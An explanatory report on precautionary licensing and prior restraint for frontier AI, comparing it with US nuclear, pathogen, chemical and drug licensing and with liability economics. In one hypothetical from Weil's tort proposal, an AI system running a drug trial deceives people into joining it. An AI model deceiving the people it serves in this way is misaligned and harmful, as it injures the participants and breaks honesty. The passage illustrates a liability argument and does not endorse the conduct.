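# Precautionary licensing and prior restraint for frontier AI development

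## What is a precautionary licence, and what counts as prior restraint?

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority usually attaches conditions and can revoke the licence. A licence is precautionary when the state requires it because of harm the activity might cause, before any harm has occurred. Governments already require such licences for nuclear material, new drugs and commercial aircraft. For several years, people in AI policy have argued over whether the state should also forbid companies to build the most capable AI models until they have shown that the models are safe.

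Some support for licensing has come from inside the industry. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, cites Senate testimony by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in favour of the kind of risk assessment before release that licences require in other dangerous trades. Jason Matheny, who then ran the research organisation RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Federal policy in the United States has since moved away from mandatory licensing. According to a Hoover Institution paper, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which AI companies share models with federal evaluators, and specified that the order should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

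### What the licence would be for

A modern AI model is a very large neural network, a program that turns a question into numbers, multiplies and adds them an enormous number of times, and turns the result back into words or pictures. The model weights are the numbers the network learns in training. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes an untrained model as an "empty structure of random numbers", which can write software or pass the bar exam only after working through massive amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so much of the licensing debate is about who may hold a copy. Models whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama models, are called open-weight models.

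Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legislators have used it as a threshold, the measured quantity or capability above which a rule applies. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models above that threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The figure was a rough stand-in for "the next generation of models".

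Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and the legal definitions do not quite match. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that "dual-use foundation models", the term in a 2023 US executive order, is not synonymous with the European Union's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Center for Data Innovation observes that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed figure.

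### One developer under seven kinds of rule

A hypothetical developer called Larch rents chips in January. It trains a frontier model from March to July, and its own engineers start using the model in August. It starts selling access in October and plans to publish the weights the following spring. In December a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's computers.

If the state relies on liability, Larch does not deal with any regulator before December. The hospital sues, and a court decides whether Larch must pay. The prospect of paying may well have made Larch more careful in the summer, but no official could have stopped the October launch.

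A disclosure law would make Larch publish facts about the model, such as its test results, around the time of release. Registration would make Larch report facts to the government instead. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a version she first proposed in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before October, Larch would file the model's size, training compute and data sources, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The filing would stay confidential, and Larch would not have to pass any test or meet any safety standard.

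A notification rule can apply earlier and require less. Larch tells the government in February that a large training run is about to start, and then starts it. The 2023 executive order worked roughly like this. Hadfield says it required developers to inform the government if they were training a model above a set size and to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. The order did not specify which tests to run, and the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025.

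Under a licensing system, Larch must apply for a licence and wait for a decision. If the licence covers training, Larch's rented chips sit idle until the authority grants it. If it covers only release, Larch can train the model all summer but may not yet be allowed to sell it in October.

With an emergency order, Larch needs no permission for anything, but officials order it to withdraw the model once they learn of the hospital attack or, if they are lucky, of an alarming test result in September. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) contrast emergency powers, which might let a government restrict dangerous AI once a true emergency has arrived, with what they call approval regulation, a system of licensing and certification that tries to prevent the emergency far in advance.

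Under a ban, Larch has no licence to apply for. A ban may be temporary, or cover only models above some level of capability. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum essay, rates a pause or ban as "safest on paper", but even advocates of a ban accept that it needs binding participation by the United States and China.

These instruments overlap, and their names don't reliably distinguish them. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies work, includes "registration" in its definition of a licence, alongside permits, certificates and approvals. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish registration from licensing. They describe registration as closer to ticking a box so that the government can monitor an activity, whereas a licensing authority reviews and deliberates before it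 lets anyone begin. But they concede that the line is blurry. American manufacturers "register" pesticides, for example, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs against benefits and may refuse. In their view, even a disclosure duty can turn into a licence or a ban if complying costs so much that only a few companies can afford to develop AI.

Hadfield's registry has a feature of this kind. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a model's registration would act as an "off-switch" that quickly halts its deployment. Larch could still launch without anyone's approval, but it could stay on the market only as long as the state allowed it. This arrangement is closer to an emergency order prepared in advance than to a licence.

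Rules can also become stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need preapproval. The assessment might take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe. The preapproval step makes the rule a licence, whatever it is called, because Larch would have to wait for the government's approval.

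### Who has to prove what

| Instrument | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The injured party must prove that Larch caused the harm and, usually, that it failed to take reasonable care | Larch keeps its money |
| Disclosure or registration | Larch must report fully and truthfully; the state must prove any omission or falsehood | Larch goes ahead |
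| Notification | Larch must give notice; nobody has to prove anything about safety | Larch goes ahead |
| Licence | Larch must prove that it meets the standard | Larch waits |
| Emergency order | The government must show the danger that its powers require | Larch goes ahead |
| Ban | Nobody; the legislature has already decided | Larch stays out |

A precautionary licence follows the ordinary American rule that applicants generally have to prove their eligibility to the agency's satisfaction, according to USLegal's legal reference guide *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*. For AI, Mark and Scher propose that companies demonstrate safety through extensive testing, threat modelling and analysis before they are allowed to market a product.

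The right-hand column probably matters more for AI than for most licensed products. A drug company can draw on an established science of what to test for and how to run the statistics. Hadfield argues that nothing comparable exists for AI, because red-teaming is largely ad hoc and keeps changing as the models do, and governments have been unable to define an acceptable result. If so, evidence will often be inconclusive, and many applications will depend on which side loses when neither can prove its case. People who favour precaution may regard that as the purpose of the rule. Opponents can answer that a company cannot prove safety with methods nobody has invented, so a licence on those terms amounts to a ban. The strength of this objection depends on the standard of proof. Larch can show today that it ran specified tests and guards the weights in a specified way, but it may be impossible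 for any company to show that its model will never cause serious harm.

The ordinary rule has an important exception. When an American licence restricts speech, Mark and Scher explain, the burden shifts to the government to justify a refusal. Whether building or releasing a model counts as speech therefore matters a great deal, and the phrase "prior restraint" complicates that question.

### Two senses of prior restraint

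In its general sense, a prior restraint is any legal bar on acting before permission is given. Every licensing requirement is one, including the requirement to hold a driving licence. In American constitutional law, the phrase refers much more narrowly to a bar on speech or publication. Mark and Scher quote the Supreme Court's definition from *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which covers orders "forbidding certain communications" before they take place.

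They distinguish two forms of prior restraint in the constitutional sense. A classic prior restraint prohibits publication outright, as when a judge orders a newspaper not to print a story, and courts presume it unlawful. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme for expression, which courts may accept if it has procedural safeguards, such as placing the burden of proof on the government.

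Requiring Larch to have a permit before it rents a large cluster of chips is a prior restraint in the general sense and, on its face, has nothing to do with publication. Ordering Larch not to publish a paper about its training method is a prior restraint in the constitutional sense as well. Selling access to a model that writes text, or posting its weights online, falls between these cases, and the law there is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, likely covers the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another, but not the weights, because weights instruct a machine and express nothing from one person to another.

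People can easily confuse the two meanings in an argument. Critics who call a chip permit a "prior restraint" apply the strong presumption against censorship to a rule that may not affect speech at all. If defenders of a licence for publishing weights treat it as ordinary product regulation, they skip the question of whether it restricts speech, which a court would certainly ask.

### The stages at which a licence could apply

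Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: acquiring hardware, training and deployment. But deployment covers acts with very different risks, and the period between training and release deserves separate treatment. A finer division gives six points at which the state could require permission.

1. Acquiring chips. Larch, or the cloud company that rents to it, needs permission to assemble a large computing cluster.
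2. Training. Larch needs permission to start the run in March, before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.
3. Holding weights. Larch needs permission to keep the file, presumably on condition that it guards the file well.
4. Internal use. Larch needs permission to put the unreleased model to work for itself.
5. Offering access. Customers send requests to Larch's servers through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The weights stay with Larch, which can cut a customer off or withdraw the model.
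6. Publishing weights. Anyone can download the model and modify it, and Larch cannot recall the copies.

Licences in other industries mostly resemble the fifth and sixth items, because the maker asks to put a finished product on the market. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, but doubt that licensing release alone would be enough in those cases. Thieves can steal a model before release, and insiders can leak it. Companies also test models on a small scale and use them in-house first, so development and deployment are hard to separate in practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that quietly uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. If licences covered only release, this developer would not need one.

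The number of licences is a separate choice from the number of stages. Smith describes a single licence, granted before development begins, with conditions that apply through training and release. He also gives an example with three licences, in which Microsoft would hold one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Alternatively, the state could license only release, but refuse the licence to anyone who had trained the model insecurely. Larch would then avoid a wait in March but still have a reason to train the model securely through the spring and summer. However, if someone stole the weights in July, the state's first chance to refuse a licence would come three months after the theft.

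### Licensing the developer or licensing the model

A licence can apply to a company or to the system it builds. Guha and colleagues find both ideas in American proposals. Some would require an authority to approve particular systems before development or deployment. Others resemble the licensing of doctors and lawyers, and would have an authority judge whether an organisation is fit to do this work.

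Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for focusing regulation on the company, although they are discussing regulation in general and do not endorse a licence. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so it makes sense to regulate the drug. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators oversee the bank. Similarly, an AI developer might let a rival state steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and regulators would discover neither by examining any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

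A spending trigger exempts small companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage, but it would also exempt a small company that had obtained a very dangerous model. A licence for the developer does not by itself require anyone to review Larch's next model before launch, even if that model can do things its predecessor could not.

The two can work together, as they do for medical devices in the United States. Guha and colleagues describe a system in which manufacturers register and list their devices with the Food and Drug Administration, while higher-risk devices may also need approval before sale and a factory inspection. Under a similar system, Larch would hold a standing licence as a company, subject to checks on its security and staff, and would apply again for each model above a threshold. Guha and colleagues note that developers change deployed systems often and that an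 update can alter a model's behaviour and risks. If Larch retrained its model in November, the authority would have to decide whether an approval granted in October still covered it.

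## How do governments license nuclear material and other dangerous substances?

In the United States, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* requires a company to get a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power, before holding plutonium or enriched uranium. The NRC's detailed rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Parts 50 and 52 cover reactors, Part 70 nuclear material, Part 73 physical security, and Part 74 keeping count of the material.

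The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now rewriting many of its regulations because President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of them in May 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives January and February 2027 as the expected dates for final rules on security, materials licensing and reactor licensing.

### What the Act forbids

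The Atomic Energy Act classifies plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as "special nuclear material". Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon needs far higher enrichment.

Section 57 of the Atomic Energy Act bars anyone from acquiring, owning, possessing, transferring, importing or exporting special nuclear material without a licence. Before 1964 the federal government owned all such material and leased it to industry, so the ban covered only government property. Congress extended the ban when it let companies own the material.

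Section 57 requires federal authorisation to take part in production abroad, but it does not forbid production inside the United States. Congress controlled domestic production by licensing the equipment. Under § 2131 of the U.S. Code, *License required*, nobody may manufacture, acquire, possess or use a "utilization or production facility" without a licence. Utilization facilities are mostly reactors, and production facilities include plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. A company that builds an extraction plant without a licence therefore breaks the law before it has any plutonium, and possessing the plutonium is a second violation.

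Section 2122, *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons*, makes it a crime to develop or possess an atomic weapon outside the government's own weapons programme, and the NRC cannot license an exception.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must refuse a licence for nuclear material if it finds that granting one would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or would pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. It may exempt certain quantities or kinds of user from licensing, but only after finding that the exemption would cause neither problem.

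Regulators issue a specific licence to a named applicant after a review, while a general licence is a regulation that gives permission to everyone who meets its terms, without an application. Part 70, for example, contains a general licence to own special nuclear material. It allows an electricity company to own fuel held in someone else's factory, but the factory's operator needs a specific licence to possess that fuel.

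### Adequate protection

For reactors, the Act's safety standard is "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC requires "reasonable assurance" that a plant provides it. Neither phrase is defined numerically. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. It also held that the NRC may not consider costs when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider them when requiring more than adequate protection.

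The standard leaves a lot to the agency's judgement. The NRC is rewriting its security rules for power reactors without changing the legal standard, so the standard cannot settle whether the new rules would be adequate. The current rules require each power reactor to have at least ten armed responders and specify how brightly a site must light its grounds. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the NRC proposes to drop both numbers and let each operator work out what its site needs. Operators could rely on local police instead of their own guards, though they would need the Commission's prior approval to rely on outside forces alone. The NRC maintains that the revised rules would still give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping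 Proposed Changes* that police have competing priorities and lack the training and resources to fight off a modern terrorist attack.

### Formula quantities

A few grams of plutonium in a laboratory and enough plutonium for a bomb both require permission, but the rules on guarding and counting become much stricter as the amount grows. The strictest rules begin at the "formula quantity", also called a Category I quantity. The eCFR's *§ 74.4 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of the regulations as it stood on 11 August 2026, gives the formula:

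*formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)*

A formula quantity is a holding of 5,000 formula grams or more. Uranium-235 counts toward that total only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more.

Suppose a company called Alder applies to hold 1,500 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,500 g of plutonium to develop new reactor fuels in a laboratory. The formula gives 1,500 + 2.5 × 1,500 = 5,250, which is above the limit of 5,000, so Alder needs Category I protection. If it applied for 1,400 g of each, the formula would give 1,400 + 2.5 × 1,400 = 4,900, and it would not need Category I protection. Plutonium is multiplied by 2.5 because a bomb needs less of it than of uranium-235. Plutonium alone therefore reaches the limit at 2 kg, compared with 5 kg for uranium-235.

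Cutting the request to 1,400 g of each material would not free Alder from security rules. Under the Category II formula, which uses a multiplier of 2, those amounts come to 4,200 g, above the 1,000 g limit.

| Plutonium held | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 g or more | General reporting and record-keeping duties begin |
| More than 15 g | Category III, "low strategic significance" |
| More than 200 g | The amount counts as enough to form a critical mass |
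| More than 500 g | Category II, "moderate strategic significance" |
| 2,000 g or more | Category I, a formula quantity |

The one-gram rule comes from the eCFR's *§ 74.2 Scope*. The 200 g figure comes from the eCFR's *§ 150.11 Critical mass* and helps determine whether the NRC or a state licenses the material, because the NRC can transfer licensing of smaller amounts to a state. For mixtures, that rule divides the amount of each material by its limit, which is 350 g for uranium-235 and 200 g each for uranium-233 and plutonium, and adds the results. A mixture of 200 g of uranium-235 and 100 g of plutonium comes to 0.57 + 0.50 = 1.07, which exceeds the limit of 1.

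Precise limits like these can produce odd results. A 25 kg batch of uranium enriched to exactly 20% contains 5,000 g of uranium-235 and is a formula quantity. A 50 kg batch enriched to 19.75% contains 9,875 g, almost twice as much, but none of it counts towards the formula, and the batch falls into Category III, the lowest of the three.

The Category II security rules, which apply to larger amounts of uranium enriched to just under 20%, date from 1979. This was a minor problem while few companies wanted such fuel, but many new reactor designs now need it. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants holding Category I and III material, but it issued no equivalent order for Category II because no fuel plant held any. The 2026 proposal would require prompt detection of thieves and measures to delay bulk theft, which the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes,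 though it opposes most of the proposal.

### From application to inspection

Alder must state in its application how much material it wants, the material's chemical form, where it will be kept and what it will be used for. Under Part 70, the NRC checks that Alder's staff have suitable training and experience, and that its equipment and procedures are good enough to protect health and property. A company that processes large amounts of material must also submit an integrated safety analysis, which lists possible accidents and the controls against each one. The company must show that the worst accidents are "highly unlikely".

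People who might be affected by a plant can ask for a hearing. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC published new rules on 3 November 2026 that sort contested cases by complexity. Several kinds of materials licence go on a track for reviews of about 12 months, while some enrichment and fuel-plant cases go on a track usually meant for 18-month reviews.

A nuclear licence can cover a narrow set of activities. Radiant Industries has applied for a licence to bring nuclear fuel for its small transportable reactors to a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), the NRC accepted the application for review on 1 May 2026 and had not granted the licence by 23 November. The licence would let Radiant receive and store fresh fuel, load it into blocks and stage it for later use.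 Radiant would need further licences to put the fuel in a reactor or test it.

Alder also has to submit a security plan. Part 73 is based on a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. For material like Alder's, the main worry is theft. Sites with Category I material currently hold four security exercises a year. The NRC proposes a maximum of three, including at least one force-on-force exercise, a full-scale test of the guards against mock attackers.

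Guards cannot easily stop an employee who takes out a few grams at a time. Material accounting is meant to catch that. At the end of each period, Alder compares what its books show with what its staff can find and measure:

*inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose Alder begins a month with 1,300 g of plutonium, receives 200 g and ships 100 g. Its books show 1,400 g. If staff measure only 1,150 g, the inventory difference is 250 g. That may mean theft, but plutonium also sticks to pipes and gloves, and every measurement has error. For certain research operations, the eCFR requires an investigation when the difference is above 200 g of plutonium and also more than three times its estimated standard error, a measure of how far the figure could be off by chance. If Alder's standard error is 20 g, the second limit is 60 g, so the 250 g difference exceeds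 both limits.

A shortfall of 150 g would not trigger this test, although it is more than seven times the standard error. Other rules partly cover such shortfalls. Alder must look for patterns in its results that suggest a hidden loss, and must investigate if the differences over a whole inventory period add up to more than three formula kilograms, which for plutonium alone is 1,200 g. The regulations are also stricter about pieces a person could easily carry off, and put material in a less sensitive class if, for example, the item weighs at least 50 kg or is at least two metres long.

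Alder has to report any theft or loss to the NRC within an hour of discovering it. Alder and the companies it trades with also report their stocks and transfers to a national database, so a shipment that Alder reports sending should also appear in the recipient's reports. NRC inspectors can visit the site to examine the material and the records.

Alder must apply for an amendment to hold more material or use it in a new way. It can change its security plan without the NRC's approval, as long as the change does not make the plan less effective. It cannot sell its licence to another company without the NRC's consent. The NRC may revoke the licence if Alder lied in its application, broke the conditions, or turns out to have a problem that would have justified refusing the licence. Once it revokes the licence, the agency can take the material back immediately. In cases of extreme importance to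 security or public safety, it can do so under the Act before the usual legal procedure.

### Separate permission to build and to operate

Under Part 50, a reactor's owner first obtains a construction permit, often before the design is complete, and later an operating licence, when the NRC can examine the plant as built. The NRC must hold a hearing on the construction permit even if nobody objects. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect in May 2026, gives the agency more freedom in how to run that hearing.

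Two-step licensing is risky for the owner, who spends most of the money before the second decision. Part 52 offers a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction and authorises both building and operation. The owner still cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets criteria in the licence. A third route, Part 53, became final in March 2026. According to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, it aims to make licensing advanced reactors faster and cheaper.

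A plant that only handles material, such as Alder's laboratory, does not need a construction permit, but its owner must currently wait nine months after applying before starting to build. In *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, the NRC proposes to remove that wait and let most such companies build at their own risk. If the NRC then refused the licence, the company could not put any material in the building. The proposal excludes uranium enrichment plants and production facilities because the Act does not allow the change for them.

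Inspections continue after a reactor opens, but the agency decides how many to carry out. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved changes to its baseline inspection programme that cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%. The licence conditions stay the same, but the NRC has fewer chances to notice a breach.

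### How IAEA safeguards detect diversion

A national licensing system cannot stop its own government from using nuclear material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that does not issue licences, addresses this risk through checks known as safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the agency check that they are not diverting their nuclear material to weapons.

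The state declares its nuclear sites and everything in them, then reports each change. Inspectors compare those reports with the operators' books. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras watch the storage areas and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency then does the same calculation as Alder, but for a whole site.

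The IAEA designs its checks to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb after allowing for waste. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into a weapon quickly.

Early IAEA safeguards relied heavily on what states chose to declare. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it declare more of their activities and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors can also take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of undeclared work.

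Accounting for nuclear material can reveal a violation but cannot stop it, as happened in North Korea. The country admitted separating a small amount of plutonium, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested in 1992 that it had done so more often than it admitted. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but the agency has no power to seize material, so other governments had to decide what to do. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

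### Pathogens, chemical weapons and drugs

Governments have built similar systems for other dangerous substances. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers whether the US government could use the laws on nuclear material, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens to oversee AI, and ranks all of them among the less promising options.

The Federal Select Agent Program covers dozens of pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register before it may hold any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also get approval for each transfer, keep an inventory and admit inspectors. Until 2002, federal law required registration only from laboratories that shipped or received these agents. Congress extended the requirement to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores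 to senators and journalists in 2001. Quantity matters less than it does for plutonium. The rules exempt small amounts of a toxin but not of a living pathogen, since anyone with a trace of it and the right skills can grow more.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes like medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare its production. Schedule 2 falls between the other two. An international body in The Hague inspects the declared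 sites.

Lists of controlled chemicals can go out of date. The Novichok nerve agents were not on any Chemical Weapons Convention schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and their addition took effect only in 2020. The treaty defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical intended as a weapon is illegal even if it is unlisted. But inspectors mostly visit plants that work with declared chemicals, so an unlisted poison can still escape routine checks.

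Under the Controlled Substances Act, drug manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, keep records and accept inspections. For the most tightly controlled drugs, the agency also sets a national limit on how much companies may produce each year. Patients do not register. A prescription makes their possession lawful, and the pharmacy records who received the drug.

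### What the systems have in common

Each system lists the substances it controls, so a chemist or customs officer can check whether a substance is covered without judging how dangerous it is. Because the substances are physical, inspectors can weigh them or test for them, and can compare stocks with records. Lawful holders must register, hold a licence or appear in someone else's records, so the authority knows where the material should be.

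Possessing these substances without permission is an offence even if no harm follows. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2272, *Violation of specific sections*, anyone who wilfully holds special nuclear material without a licence, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The maximum is life in prison if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2272*). Knowingly holding a listed pathogen without registration carries up to five years in prison, and holding a controlled drug without a prescription is a crime in any amount.

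Prosecutors still have to prove what the person knew or intended. A scrap dealer who unknowingly buys a container with plutonium in it is not guilty, because the crime must be committed "wilfully", and a chemical that also has peaceful uses legally counts as a weapon only if someone means to use it as one. But prosecutors don't have to wait for an explosion, an outbreak or a poisoning, or show that one was likely. If the FBI finds two kilograms of unlicensed plutonium in a garage, holding it is already a crime, though the owner's plans for it affect the sentence.

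## When is it justified to require permission before any harm has occurred?

Most risky activities need no licence. People may cut down trees in their own gardens, but they must pay for the damage if a tree falls on a neighbour's garage. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares this approach, liability, with safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. He identifies four considerations: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

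### What the threat of a lawsuit can deter

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the comparison into algebra. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x + p(x) × h*

A firm that worries only about lawsuits minimises

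*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

The damages a firm can expect to pay equal the chance that someone sues multiplied by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it. If there is only an even chance that the victims will sue, the firm will spend on safety as if the harm were $50 billion. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls a firm's inability to pay in full the "judgment-proof problem" and lists safety regulation and minimum asset requirements among the remedies.

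This example no longer fits the largest AI companies. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) cites a press report that Anthropic is preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion. Such a company would be worth more than the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, but much of its value depends on investors' hopes for future profits, which would probably collapse on the day of the disaster. Smaller developers could not cover the damage even at their current valuations. The writer argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe that threatened all of humanity.

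The chance of a lawsuit depends on whether victims can trace the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours liability over licensing, expects AI harms to be easier to trace than those of greenhouse gases. But his *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) also describes a hypothetical case in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI, under pressure, rushes out a system that hurts people. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for that harm.

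Firms usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell firms apart, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Weil thinks government agencies understand frontier AI much less well than the companies that build it. Shavell also considers the case where the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, they take too little care even when they expect to be sued. A government might have such knowledge from secret intelligence about terrorist groups. Trout (2025) finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that young industries with many start-ups tend to attract overconfident founders, which is another reason to distrust developers' own estimates.

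Shavell (2008) cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit costs a dollar or more in legal expenses and people's time. But those costs arise only after an accident, while a regulator has to check firms that would never have caused one. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this makes the negligence rule, under which careless parties pay for the harm they cause, cheaper to enforce than regulation. The saving is probably small for frontier AI, since a regulator would have only a handful of developers to check. It would be much larger if everyone who ran a downloaded model needed a licence.

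Lawsuits and rules can also work together. In Shavell's numerical example, each of many parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best rule on its own would require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If each party owns $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone works better than that rule. It works better still to keep liability and lower the required spending to $70, because the fear of lawsuits makes most parties spend more than that anyway. If each party owns $60,000 and faces a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the rule works better than liability alone, and adding liability to the rule brings no further benefit.

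For AI, this suggests leaving ordinary harms mainly to the courts and using advance rules for harms too large for a company to pay for. That alone doesn't justify a licence, because a government can set a safety standard, inspect companies and fine those that fall short without making anyone wait for permission. A licence is most useful when the first accident could be catastrophic.

### Could better liability do the job?

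In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making companies pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each victim could collect a further $20 million in punitive damages. Companies that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent the disaster as well as the smaller harms.

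Courts would resist awarding these punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that such damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that judges dislike awards many times larger than the harm. In his example, the ratio is 200 to 1. The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because if a model's first serious failure were the catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages.

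Weil would therefore also make developers buy insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy its model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. For a small developer it would work much like a licence, except that an insurer would make the decision. He was still defending this approach in a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for February 2026.

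Insurers may not do the job well without help. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would produce the best results, and that the government would have to require the insurance. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, could also raise insurance costs for the people it is supposed to protect by more than the extra safety is worth.

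American nuclear law combines regulation with limited liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to buy insurance but caps what they can owe after an accident. Weil thinks this approach would be a mistake for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. That is a reason to keep developers liable, but it also makes a licence harder to design.

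### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how large a risk must be to justify a licence. Let p be the probability of a disaster over some period, H the harm it would do, e the share of the risk that licensing removes, and C the cost of licensing over the same period, including the benefits people lose while useful models wait for approval.

Without a licence, the expected loss is p × H. With one, it is p × (1 − e) × H, plus the cost C. The licence pays when

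*p × e × H > C*

or, rearranged,

*p > C ÷ (e × H)*

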